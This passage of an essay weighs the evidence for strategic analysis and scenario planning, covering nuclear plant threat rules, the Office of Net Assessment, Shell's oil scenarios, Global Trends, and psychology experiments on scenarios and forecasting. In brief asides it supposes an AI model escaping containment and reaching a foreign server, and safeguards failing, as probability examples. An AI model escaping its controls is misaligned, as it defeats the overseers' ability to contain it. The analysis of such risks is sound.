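Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand an earthquake of a stated size, which they call the design basis earthquake. In the 1970s American regulators applied the same idea to attackers with the design basis threat, a specified attacker that a nuclear facility must be able to defeat. The public version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule describes a well-trained, well-armed group that may have an insider's help, a vehicle bomb or the means for a cyberattack. The commission keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons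 secret.

The commission can enforce this rule without an agreed probability of attack. Each plant's owner has to show that the plant's guards, barriers and alarms would stop the specified group, and a mock attack force tests them at least once every three years. Like the satisficing rule for comparing policies, the test has a fixed threshold that the plant either meets or fails.

Analysis and action are more closely connected here than in any of the other cases. When the commission added vehicle bombs to the threat in 1994, plants had to put up vehicle barriers. The mock attacks also give quick feedback. During the 1990s they revealed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested, and the owners then had to fix them. These results make the plants look somewhat better than they were, because the guards usually knew when an exercise was coming.

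It is harder to credit analysts with choosing the right attacker to plan for. The commission added vehicle bombs to the threat that plants must defend against only after February 1993, when an intruder drove a car into the grounds of the Three Mile Island plant and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with a van. It assumed a still stronger threat after the attacks of September 2001. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that commission staff had dropped some weapons from their draft of that second revision after the nuclear industry objected. The auditors said this made it appear that the commission had chosen a threat the industry could afford to defend against.

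No armed group has attacked an American reactor in the way the rule describes. The guards may have deterred such groups, or none may have wanted to try. Passing a mock attack is therefore evidence about the guards, but it is little evidence of how likely or how strong a real attack would be. A regulator who specified what kind of thief an AI company must keep away from its model weights would have the same difficulty, and would also need to decide how much say the companies should have in the specification.

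### Crediting analysis with decisions

A study causes a decision only to the extent that it makes the decision more likely. Suppose the Air Force had an 80 per cent chance of bringing its bombers home with RAND's study and a 60 per cent chance without it. The study would then have raised the chance by 20 percentage points. Historians know only that the bombers came home. To estimate the chance without the study, they would need a comparison group, such as similar decisions that officials made without one, and there are very few of those in nuclear strategy.

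The choice of cases makes the problem worse. RAND produced many studies for the Air Force in the 1950s, and writers naturally remember one that the Air Force acted on. A fair success rate would have to include the reports that nobody used.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison came in 1976, when the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, gave secret evidence on Soviet strategy to a panel of outsiders known as Team B. The panel reached a more alarming conclusion than the agency's analysts. But Bush's officials had chosen people already known for such views, so the experiment could not show whether the difference came from a fresh look at the evidence or from the choice of panelists. Some of Team B's forecasts were specific enough to check. It thought the Soviets might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had built fewer than half that many. A better trial would have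 used several panels with different views and asked each for dated predictions.

Secrecy makes it harder to check whether an exercise influenced anyone than whether an intelligence estimate was accurate. Censors have removed whole passages from the 1961 missile estimate, but readers can still compare its conclusions with the number of missiles later found. The passages missing from the report on the Proud Prophet exercise are the ones about the exercise's consequences.

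Participants have also written much of the history. Marshall criticised the CIA's spending estimates while he was in government, and more than 40 years later he helped to write an account that also criticised them. Karber and Bracken are the main sources on Proud Prophet. Bird, who co-wrote a CIA symposium study of the missile gap in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, had spent 32 years as an analyst at the agency. Participants know things that no outsider could learn from the files, but most of them also have some reason to remember the work as important.

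Case histories can disprove a claim of influence more easily than they can confirm one. The chronology rules out the story that Proud Prophet led to the missile shield, but no single document could show that Weinberger would have kept his old plans if he had never played in the game. The cases also show how analysis can go wrong, such as when a reader mistakes what a rival could build for what it will build. Planners can guard against such errors without knowing how common they are.

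### The Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, lasted just over 51 years. The Department of Defense (2026) lists only two permanent directors, Marshall and James Baker, a retired Air Force officer who took over in May 2015. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth abolished the office and the director's post on 13 March 2025.

The office employed about a dozen civilians and officers and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Outside researchers did much of its work on contract. Over the decades it ran thousands of wargames, often with the armed services or think tanks.

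The office's defenders mainly cite its work on China. CNAS credits the office with concluding in the 1990s that Beijing intended to build the capacity to overturn the American-led order, when many in Washington expected China to become a cooperative power. The office later championed Air-Sea Battle, a plan for war with China that would begin with strikes on Chinese long-range radars. Both examples are evidence that the office took up an important subject early, but they don't establish that its diagnosis was right in detail or that the Pentagon spent its money better as a result.

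The second argument for the office is its independence. It sent its findings directly to senior leaders so that other officials could not block them or water them down. An official responsible for a policy may not welcome a subordinate's account of its weaknesses. When the Pentagon planned some years ago to place the office under the undersecretary for policy, members of Congress introduced a bill to stop the move, as Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Propose Bill to Prevent Pentagon from Moving Office of Net Assessment* reports. But the office's influence depended on whether the Secretary of the day liked its director. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s.

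Defenders also cite the office's low cost. It took $20 million of an $850 billion Pentagon budget, or about $1 in every $42,500, so even a tiny improvement in how the rest was spent would have covered its cost. But the same argument would justify almost any small office, and it holds only if the office did improve that spending.

The office's most persistent critic was Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, who called it "wasteful and ineffective". Five weeks before the closure, he wrote to Hegseth asking for details of its net assessments since 2007 and its contracts over the previous decade, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. He was concerned that the office was no longer doing net assessment. A 2019 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general had already partly supported his complaint about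 spending, finding that the office had not kept adequate records for about $1 million of contracts with one outside academic.

Other critics said the office neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant threats. That objection is weak, because the office's job was to look decades ahead and many others in the Pentagon were working on those wars. The complaint about missing net assessments is more serious, because an office can commission interesting studies for years without combining them into a comparison of the two sides. Outsiders can't easily judge how far this happened. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote that some of the office's products went to only one or two readers.

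The office's contracts also weaken the testimony in its favour. Thomas Mahnken, who told the New York Times that the country was giving up a guide to a new Cold War, runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. In Marshall's time that think tank reportedly received almost $3 million a year from the office, about 40 per cent of its budget, according to The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*. The Nation's *The Man From ONA* notes that many former members of Marshall's staff had moved to industry, universities and military think tanks. People with these connections are often the best informed about the office, and their arguments may be sound, but their praise is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

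Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment's civilian staff reassigned, its officers returned to their services and its contracts cancelled, but he also gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said the department would rebuild it. In June 2026, more than a year after the plan was due, the Pentagon's historians still listed the post of director of net assessment as disestablished, and their list of current officials included no one in that post.

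## What the record of companies and civilian agencies shows

Outside defence, the best-known case for scenario planning is Royal Dutch Shell's preparation for the oil crisis of October 1973. The company's history of its scenarios, Shell (2013), includes a chapter titled "Shell's 1973 oil shock scenario success". However, Pierre Wack, who led the work, admits in his Harvard Business Review article *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) to several false starts and a mixed reception among Shell's managers.

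### Shell's oil scenarios

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that forecast its business six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Longer studies soon suggested that oil would become scarce enough for sellers to set the terms. Wack, then at Shell's French company, built four scenarios by crossing two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open its oil market. He found them unhelpful because they only restated what managers already knew to be uncertain. A set of four that Shell's top managers saw in 1971 had the same fault. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell planner and a former Shell executive, say in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that the two-axis grid was never central at Shell, though many people associate it with the company.

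Wack's team then studied what each oil-producing government wanted. Iran's reserves would start to shrink in the late 1970s, so it would gain more by raising prices than by pumping faster. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. Indonesia needed the money but lacked the oil. Wack concluded that no exporter had both the means and the motive to keep up with demand, which was rising quickly in America, Europe and Japan. This analysis was closer to Marshall's way of studying a rival than to a grid.

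In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when a price agreement between the companies and the producers was due for renegotiation. Its three scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. The planners wrote the second family, in which there was enough energy, mainly to show managers how much luck that would take. One of its scenarios needed "three miracles": very large oil discoveries in every region at once, producers willing to use up their reserves for money they couldn't spend, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity.

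Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30 per cent in each region. If there were three regions with independent chances, the probability of finding enough in all of them would be 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. Wack's successors often said that scenarios should be plausible rather than probable, but Wack used low odds to persuade managers to give up their usual view of the future.

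By 1973 the planners were certain that prices would rise steeply and left open only when, by how much and how people would react. They added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or 15 years late, so that managers could estimate how much they would regret preparing too soon. The central claim was therefore a forecast. It was right about the direction of prices, but the embargo came about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had assumed.

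### What Shell's managers did

In response to the 1972 scenarios, top managers extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger national companies, and decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. The planners thought they had also convinced many managers at the next level. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were actively preparing for a disruption. He believed the 1973 version did better, but added that the crisis that October converted any managers who still had doubts.

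Wack describes two more specific effects. Shell gave its national companies more freedom to decide for themselves, because the shock would affect each country differently, and he believed this helped them adjust faster. He also writes that simulating the shock at different points in the business cycle led Shell to prepare for a much worse recession than it otherwise would have. His colleague Jefferson remembers this differently. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), Jefferson recalls that when he joined as chief economist in January 1974, he thought the growth and inflation estimates then in circulation were too optimistic.

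According to Jefferson, Shell's planners in January 1971 could not imagine oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In January 1973 their highest scenario reached $6.15. Jefferson says he had privately told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12, and that the actual rise was in line with this. A manager who tested a refinery against the highest 1973 scenario price would therefore have tested it against little more than half the actual price.

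One large purchase can be traced more directly to the scenarios. A 1971 scenario described a world that relied much more on coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, later said that his planners' work had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear energy. Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought back the stake in 1981. The scenarios drew managers' attention to nuclear power, but managers could not use them to judge whether this reactor was worth buying.

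### The dispute over credit

Historians disagree about how much the scenarios changed Shell. In *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022), Turnbull reports that Bretton Fosbrook doubts they had much effect on operations and attributes Wack's reputation partly to later self-promotion. Turnbull, who worked from Wack's papers and British government archives, replies that the scenarios did influence the company, but adds that other oil companies also warned governments of shortages. According to Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a BP study predicted in 1967 that the producers' cartel, OPEC, would restrict supply.

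Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work but found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors. Both had worked for Shell and admired the method, so they had good reason to report any examples they found. They do think that scenarios about a particular project or country led directly to better decisions, and that the global ones helped only indirectly.

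Andersson and Turnbull also see Shell's scenarios as a means of persuasion. Shell feared that governments would nationalise oil or regulate oil companies more tightly. In a 1973 report, its planners advised showing producers that consuming countries had other options, including using less oil. Turnbull argues that Shell promoted energy conservation in its warnings to the British government partly to protect its freedom to operate. Even a well-researched scenario can omit futures that its sponsor does not want to discuss.

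Admirers often list the events that Shell's scenarios anticipated and leave out the scenarios that did not come true. The management magazine strategy+business lists the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, the price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Shell produced 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates between 1971 and 2013. One miss was "Carter Miracle", a 1977 scenario in which President Carter's moral leadership restored the world's confidence. Some misses are unavoidable, because at most one of several conflicting scenarios can come true.

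A better argument for the method is that working through several futures may help managers notice a change that none of those futures included. Vecchiato makes this case for Shell's business in Russia. Shell's scenarios described the growing importance of gas and a more interventionist Russian state. He argues that they did not predict the changes that followed but helped managers recognise and respond to them. Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia. That decision looks less successful in light of later events. Shell gave up control of its main Russian gas project to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, in 2006, and announced its withdrawal from the country after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

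### The US Coast Guard

The Coast Guard has run scenario exercises for more than 25 years. It began in 1998 with the Long View project, which it revised after the attacks of September 2001 and renamed Evergreen in 2003, according to CNAS (2022). Officers and outside specialists meet in workshops to consider how the service would fare in several possible futures over the next 20 years. Ziegler (2024) reports in *Paratus Futurum* that by 2024 the staff had organised scores of these workshops and had also tried a strategic game.

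In *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, Scoblic uses the Coast Guard to challenge the common explanation that governments neglect the long term because elections reward quick results. Scoblic thinks officials also concentrate on the present to cope with a future they can't predict. Longer terms of office would not remove that temptation, but practice at thinking about uncertainty might.

Scoblic traced the Long View exercise's effects on decisions by following its ideas into what the service did after September 2001, using documents and the recollections of people involved. His 2020 Harvard Business Review article, *Learning from the Future*, gives the example of "maritime domain awareness", the ability to know which vessels are approaching the country and what they are doing. Long View participants had recommended it before the attacks made it urgent.

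This is better evidence than a resemblance between a scenario and a later event, because the proposal was written first, but it doesn't show how much difference the exercise made. After the attacks, American security agencies had reason to track ships, and in 2002 Congress passed a law requiring many ships to carry identification transmitters. The Coast Guard would probably have adopted the idea without Long View, so the benefit of the exercise would be the months it saved.

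RAND researchers reached a less favourable conclusion in 2020. In a passage that CNAS quotes, they wrote that the Coast Guard's strategy-making and planning "generally lack obvious connections" to structured foresight. Both findings could be right, because officers may think more flexibly after a workshop but return to a budget process that is unaffected by it.

Popiel, an Evergreen manager, told the IBM Center for The Business of Government in an interview that he wanted staff to identify a strategic challenge early, link it to a future gap in the service's capabilities, and link that gap to the budget. An auditor could check each link by listing every gap from one cycle and counting how many were funded within, say, five years. If gaps identified through ordinary planning were funded just as often, Evergreen would deserve little credit for the spending.

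Evergreen's organisers made such an audit harder when they decided, as an experiment, to stop writing strategies within each four-year cycle. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the programme aimed to produce innovative strategies and to create an organisation that "thinks, as well as acts, with strategic intent". The second aim may well matter more, but it is harder to audit because habits of thought, unlike strategies, leave no written record.

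### Global Trends

American intelligence analysts wrote for a much wider audience. From 1997 they published a *Global Trends* report every four or five years, each covering the next 15 to 20 years. *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* credits the series with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and greater international migration. The 2008 edition described a new respiratory disease spreading around the world by 2025 and named China among the places where it might begin. In one scenario from the 2017 edition, a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced global travel.

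These passages closely matched what happened with COVID-19, but epidemiologists had been giving similar warnings for years. The analysts also wrote that a pandemic "could" occur, which would have been true even if none had. The 2008 passage was a good warning, but its usefulness depended on how officials responded, and American preparations for COVID-19 were poor in many respects.

The record also includes misses. The 2004 edition projected strong growth in the world economy and did not prepare readers for the financial crisis four years later. The 2008 edition did not predict how quickly shale drilling would raise American oil and gas production. In 2012, the analysts reviewed the first four editions and found that they had correctly predicted China's rise and Russia's decline, but that China's power had consistently grown faster than they expected. Underestimating the speed of a change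 can be harmful even when the predicted direction is right, because a government may conclude that it has another decade to prepare.

In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the *Global Trends* reports. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director, announced the decision on 20 August as part of large cuts to the office. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. It adds that Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 report, found that it broke professional standards of analysis, and objected that it ran counter to the president's national security priorities. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials gave the New York Times another explanation, that the draft's discussion of the threat from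 climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

Gabbard did not publish the report, so outsiders can't judge its quality. But conflict with current priorities is a poor test of a report about the next 20 years, because such a report is useful mainly for identifying dangers that those priorities neglect. In September 2026 ODNI still listed the elimination of "politicized offices" among its achievements.

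Two weeks before Gabbard's announcement, the Coast Guard described new Evergreen reports on space, Antarctica, seabed security and "gray zone" competition, meaning hostile acts short of war (Shapiro, 2025, *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond*). Two cases are too few to be sure, but Evergreen may be safer because it advises one service about its own missions, whereas *Global Trends* told the public about subjects the parties disagree on.

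### Moore's law as a shared plan

Shell's planners wanted their warnings to affect what governments did. Companies in the semiconductor industry went further and used a forecast to coordinate their investments. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the kind of chip that was cheapest to make had doubled about every year. He projected that it would rise from about 60 to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years, which reduces growth over a decade from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

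Moore was extrapolating from a trend, but the industry gradually turned his observation into a schedule. In 1992 American chip companies, with government and university researchers, began a joint roadmap covering the next 15 years. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the decade. The roadmap set a target date for each new generation of chips and listed what each would require from printing machines, materials and testing equipment. It marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where the schedule was most likely to fail.

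A shared schedule helps because no supplier can profit from a new generation alone. Suppose a company that makes printing machines can spend $1 billion on the next generation and earn $2 billion if five other suppliers are also ready, but nothing if any of them is late. It should invest only if the chance that all five are ready is above one half. If it thinks each has a 70 per cent chance of being on time, independently of the others, the joint chance is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, and it should not invest. If a credible roadmap raises each chance to 95 per cent, the joint chance is 77 per cent and investing makes sense. The other suppliers reason in the same way, so they are more likely to invest and meet the date if they believe the others will too.

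The roadmap can't have created the trend, which was about 30 years old by 1992. It may have kept the trend going or sped it up. In the late 1990s companies treated the published dates as the pace to beat, and later editions moved some generations to earlier dates. But competition and growing demand for computers would also have pushed companies to move faster, and there was no second chip industry without a roadmap to compare with this one.

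A forecast like Moore's law is useful when the people who can bring about the result want it, need one another's help and can find out early if the plan is failing. It then comes true partly because people work to meet it, so it misleads anyone who takes it for a law of nature. Around 2005, clock speeds stopped rising much, mainly because chips ran too hot, although the number of transistors kept growing. Software companies that had read Moore's law as a promise of ever-faster processors had to rewrite programs to run on several processor cores at once. The chip industry's joint roadmap ended in 2016, by which time only a handful of companies could afford to build the most advanced chips.

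A self-fulfilling forecast can do harm by helping to bring about an outcome that nobody wants. If two governments each expect the other to rush a dangerous technology into use, both may rush, and each will then regard its forecast as confirmed. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If governments had responded to Shell's warnings by cutting oil consumption sharply in 1972, the price might have risen less, and the scenarios would have looked wrong because governments had acted on them. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a forecast that is meant to change behaviour, and a planner should ask who will read it and what they will do in response.

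### Surveys of company performance

Case histories usually concern one famous company, so researchers have also compared many companies. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz. The companies reported that formal foresight work, which includes scenario planning, improved their ability to perceive change, to interpret and respond to it, to influence others and to learn. These self-reported benefits do not include higher profit.

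In a study published in 2018, Rohrbeck and Menes Kum compared the foresight practices of about 80 companies in 2008 with their financial results in 2015. Companies whose practices matched the needs of their industry were 33 per cent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200 per cent more. Success in 2015 cannot have produced the foresight measured seven years earlier, but companies that were already well run in 2008 may have had both better foresight and better prospects.

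An invented example shows how large a false effect can be. Suppose that scenario planning has no effect on the success of 50 well-run and 50 badly run companies. Forty of the well-run companies use it, and 60 per cent of well-run companies beat their competitors whether they use it or not. Ten of the badly run companies use it, and 30 per cent of badly run companies beat their competitors either way. Among the 50 users, 24 well-run and three badly run companies succeed, or 54 per cent. Among the 50 non-users, six well-run and 12 badly run companies succeed, or 36 per cent. A survey would find that users had an advantage of 18 percentage points, all of it due to better management. Researchers can adjust for differences such as size and past profit, but good management is hard to measure.

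The bias can also make scenario planning look less useful than it is. Surveys by the consulting firm Bain, which Wilkinson and Kupers also cite, recorded an "abrupt and sustained surge" in its use after the attacks of September 2001. If companies take up the method when they are in trouble, its users will look worse than average even if it helps them. Companies also differ in how thoroughly they adopt it. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) reports that the method became established at Shell only after training, coordination and a redesign of the whole planning system. A survey that groups such a company with one that held a single workshop may miss a real benefit.

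Shell could have made a more informative comparison in 1973, between the decision centres that had begun to prepare for a disruption, about a third by Wack's count, and those that had not. They all belonged to the same company and faced the same shock, but Wack doesn't say how the two groups fared. The centres that prepared had chosen to do so, and their managers may have been more alert to begin with. To remove that doubt, Shell would have had to choose at random which centres saw the scenarios first.

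## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

If a scenario has five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Each step would need to be just over 87 per cent likely for the whole scenario to be more likely than not. In general, *P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*), which can never be more than *P*(*A*). Adding a detail to a scenario therefore makes it less likely or, at best, leaves its probability unchanged.

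People often treat added detail as though it made a story more likely. Psychologists have tested this by showing different people different versions of the same story. They have also tested whether working through scenarios improves judgement.

### When a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, but the forecasters' average estimate for it was more than three times as high.

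| Who answered | Outcome | Added cause | Estimate for outcome alone | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet relations suspended | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| 245 students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

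(The averages are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from swamping the rest.)

Separate groups answered each version, so no forecaster contradicted himself. An advantage of this design, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, is that nobody who saw only the shorter statement could have taken it to mean a rupture without an invasion. But the design also allows another explanation, that the mention of Poland reminded one group of a route to a rupture that the other had overlooked. In that case, 0.47 per cent was a better estimate than 0.14 per cent.

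In a further test, 115 students saw both statements side by side, so a reminder can't explain the result. They had to say whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of these students, 58 per cent wrongly chose the longer description. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the question so that the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. The link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to have caused much of the error. Scenario writers work hard to supply such links, because a story without them is implausible.

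Judging plans by scenarios also favours those that need everything to go right. Suppose a plan for containing an AI model needs five safeguards to work, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working. The story in which all five work is easy to tell, but there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one fails. That risk is spread over many different failures, each of which looks unlikely.

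Tversky and Kahneman still thought planners could use scenarios to stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or put bounds on a probability. They warned against using a scenario as the main way to estimate how likely something is. They also found that people made far fewer errors when they gave counts of people instead of percentages. An official could use the same method by asking in how many of 100 similar situations a model would escape, and in how many of those it would also reach a foreign server.

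### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about 20 years scoring political experts' forecasts, took some of these experts through scenario exercises. He described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised them for Econlib (2006). The experts imagined ways Canada might break up and ways Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards they judged every outcome more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

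Anyone who bet on such numbers would lose money whatever happened. Suppose an expert gives a 70 per cent chance to Canada holding together, 50 per cent to Quebec alone leaving and 38 per cent to a wider break-up (the split is invented). She should be willing to pay $70, $50 and $38 for three tickets, each of which pays $100 if its outcome occurs. She would spend $158 and collect $100, because only one of the outcomes can occur.

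Scaling the estimates down to add up to 100 afterwards doesn't undo the effect. This expert would get about 44, 32 and 24. If she started at 70, 20 and 10, the exercise has more than doubled her estimate of a wider break-up and lowered her estimate of Canada's survival to below 50%. Tetlock's explanation is that someone who follows one vivid branch after another finds it hard to keep all the remaining possibilities in mind.

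The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The effect was worst for "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, when they worked on their own subject. Foxes normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. LeCompte notes in a review of *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts who predict too much change are usually the doctrinaire ones. In these exercises, however, hedgehogs avoided the error because they dismissed the odd scenarios.

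The loss of accuracy is less certain than the error in the totals. Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are wrong whatever happens, but the loss of accuracy was judged by what happened in two countries. In one of them, Canada, the outcome could easily have been different, since Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point. Caplan's summary also gives no sample size.

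### Studies that found benefits

Experiments on overconfidence often ask people for a range instead of a probability. If a manager gives 90 per cent ranges for many quantities, about nine in ten should contain the true figure. Most people's ranges are too narrow. In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), MBA students forecast figures such as profit margins and market shares for strategic issues they had chosen themselves, and they gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

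Wider ranges are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too narrow, and Schoemaker had no comparison group. Students who thought about the question again, or whose teacher told them to widen their ranges, might have done the same. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. They were forecasting matters such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population up to five decades ahead. Schoemaker's business students probably knew much more about their subjects, which could also explain the difference.

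*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as gains or as losses. A minister shows this bias if she approves a safeguard that "stops 90 per cent of attacks" but rejects one that "lets 10 per cent through". Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategic planning tools did. The comparison is useful because any structured exercise might help people who would otherwise decide at once. But the students rated their own decisions, and people who have enjoyed a workshop may well think they chose better.

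*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) tested people much closer to the intended users. The researchers ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose investments, such as roads, railways and ports, for the next 30 years. The agencies picked the participants, who included company owners, transport executives and government planners. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Experts gave recommendations before seeing a scenario, after working through the one they were assigned, and after hearing about all of them.

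| Workshop | What the researchers compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department, 16 investments | Share of 343 judgements held with the highest confidence | 46% | 46% |
| Ocean port, 15 investments | Average confidence across 285 judgements | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Federal agency, 13 types of infrastructure | Share of 351 recommendations for the least flexible strategy | 65% | 50% |

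Average confidence hardly changed, but individual experts changed their views a lot. At the port, experts changed 70 per cent of their judgements or their confidence in them. After working through a single scenario, they tended to change their judgements to fit it. When experts changed their judgement of an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changes. For investments the group considered wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53 per cent overall.

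This result is partly circular because the experts whose opinions changed also voted on which investments were useful, so an argument that persuaded them would have affected both measures. The simplest reading is still that studying one scenario on its own for a morning makes people more favourable to the policies that work in it. An official who reads only a take-off scenario will probably come to favour policies for take-off.

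At the federal agency, support for the two most flexible of the four strategies rose from 20 per cent to 34 per cent. This is the most encouraging finding, because adaptive planning depends on such a shift. The size of the increase is uncertain, however. The 351 recommendations came from only 27 people, but the significance test treated them as independent. None of the workshops had a control group. The organisers had spent the day asking which investments would be useful in most scenarios, so the experts could guess which answers the organisers valued. Nobody yet knows whether the flexible strategies will turn out better.

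Phadnis and his co-authors wrote in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that there was almost no evidence about executives. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes a similar gap in the wider literature, where the many success stories reveal little about when the method fails or why it works.

### A randomised test with scored answers

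The best test of accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date, and could update their answers until each question closed. The researchers scored 85 questions in the first year.

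Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, the two errors in earlier exercises by Tetlock, one of the researchers. Probability training taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

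Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training helped more. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Each score is a simple average of three groups: people who worked alone, people who saw others' forecasts, and people who worked in teams. This version of the score adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so an answer of 50 per cent to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, twice its score on the scale used for Metaculus.

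| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped mostly in the first week and made almost no difference later. Perhaps imagining more possibilities is most useful when little news is available. The pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers tested both kinds of training together in each period. In the second year, they kept only the most effective approaches and dropped scenario training.

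Scenarios can therefore be compatible with accurate forecasting, at least when people also learn about the usual errors. The experiment can't separate the benefit of imagining futures from that of the warnings. No participant wrote or studied a full scenario of the kind planners use. The questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, whereas most scenarios cover decades.

### How the same effect can help and harm

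A single effect could explain most of these results, even though they look contradictory. If people give more weight to whatever they have pictured in detail, a scenario's effect on their judgement depends on what they believed beforehand and on how the researcher asks the question.

Suppose the true chance of a serious surprise is 20 per cent. On the ordinary Brier scale from 0 to 1, a forecaster who says *q* when the true chance is *r* has an expected penalty of (*q* − *r*)² compared with one who says *r*. An overconfident official who says 5 per cent therefore has an expected penalty of 0.0225. A scenario exercise that raises her estimate to 30 per cent reduces the penalty to 0.01, but one that raises it to 50 per cent increases the penalty to 0.09, four times the original. If the exercise changes the estimate of a colleague who already said 20 per cent, it can only make it worse. This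 may be why scenario exercises harmed the forecasts of Tetlock's foxes most, since they had less overconfidence to correct and were more willing to take strange stories seriously.

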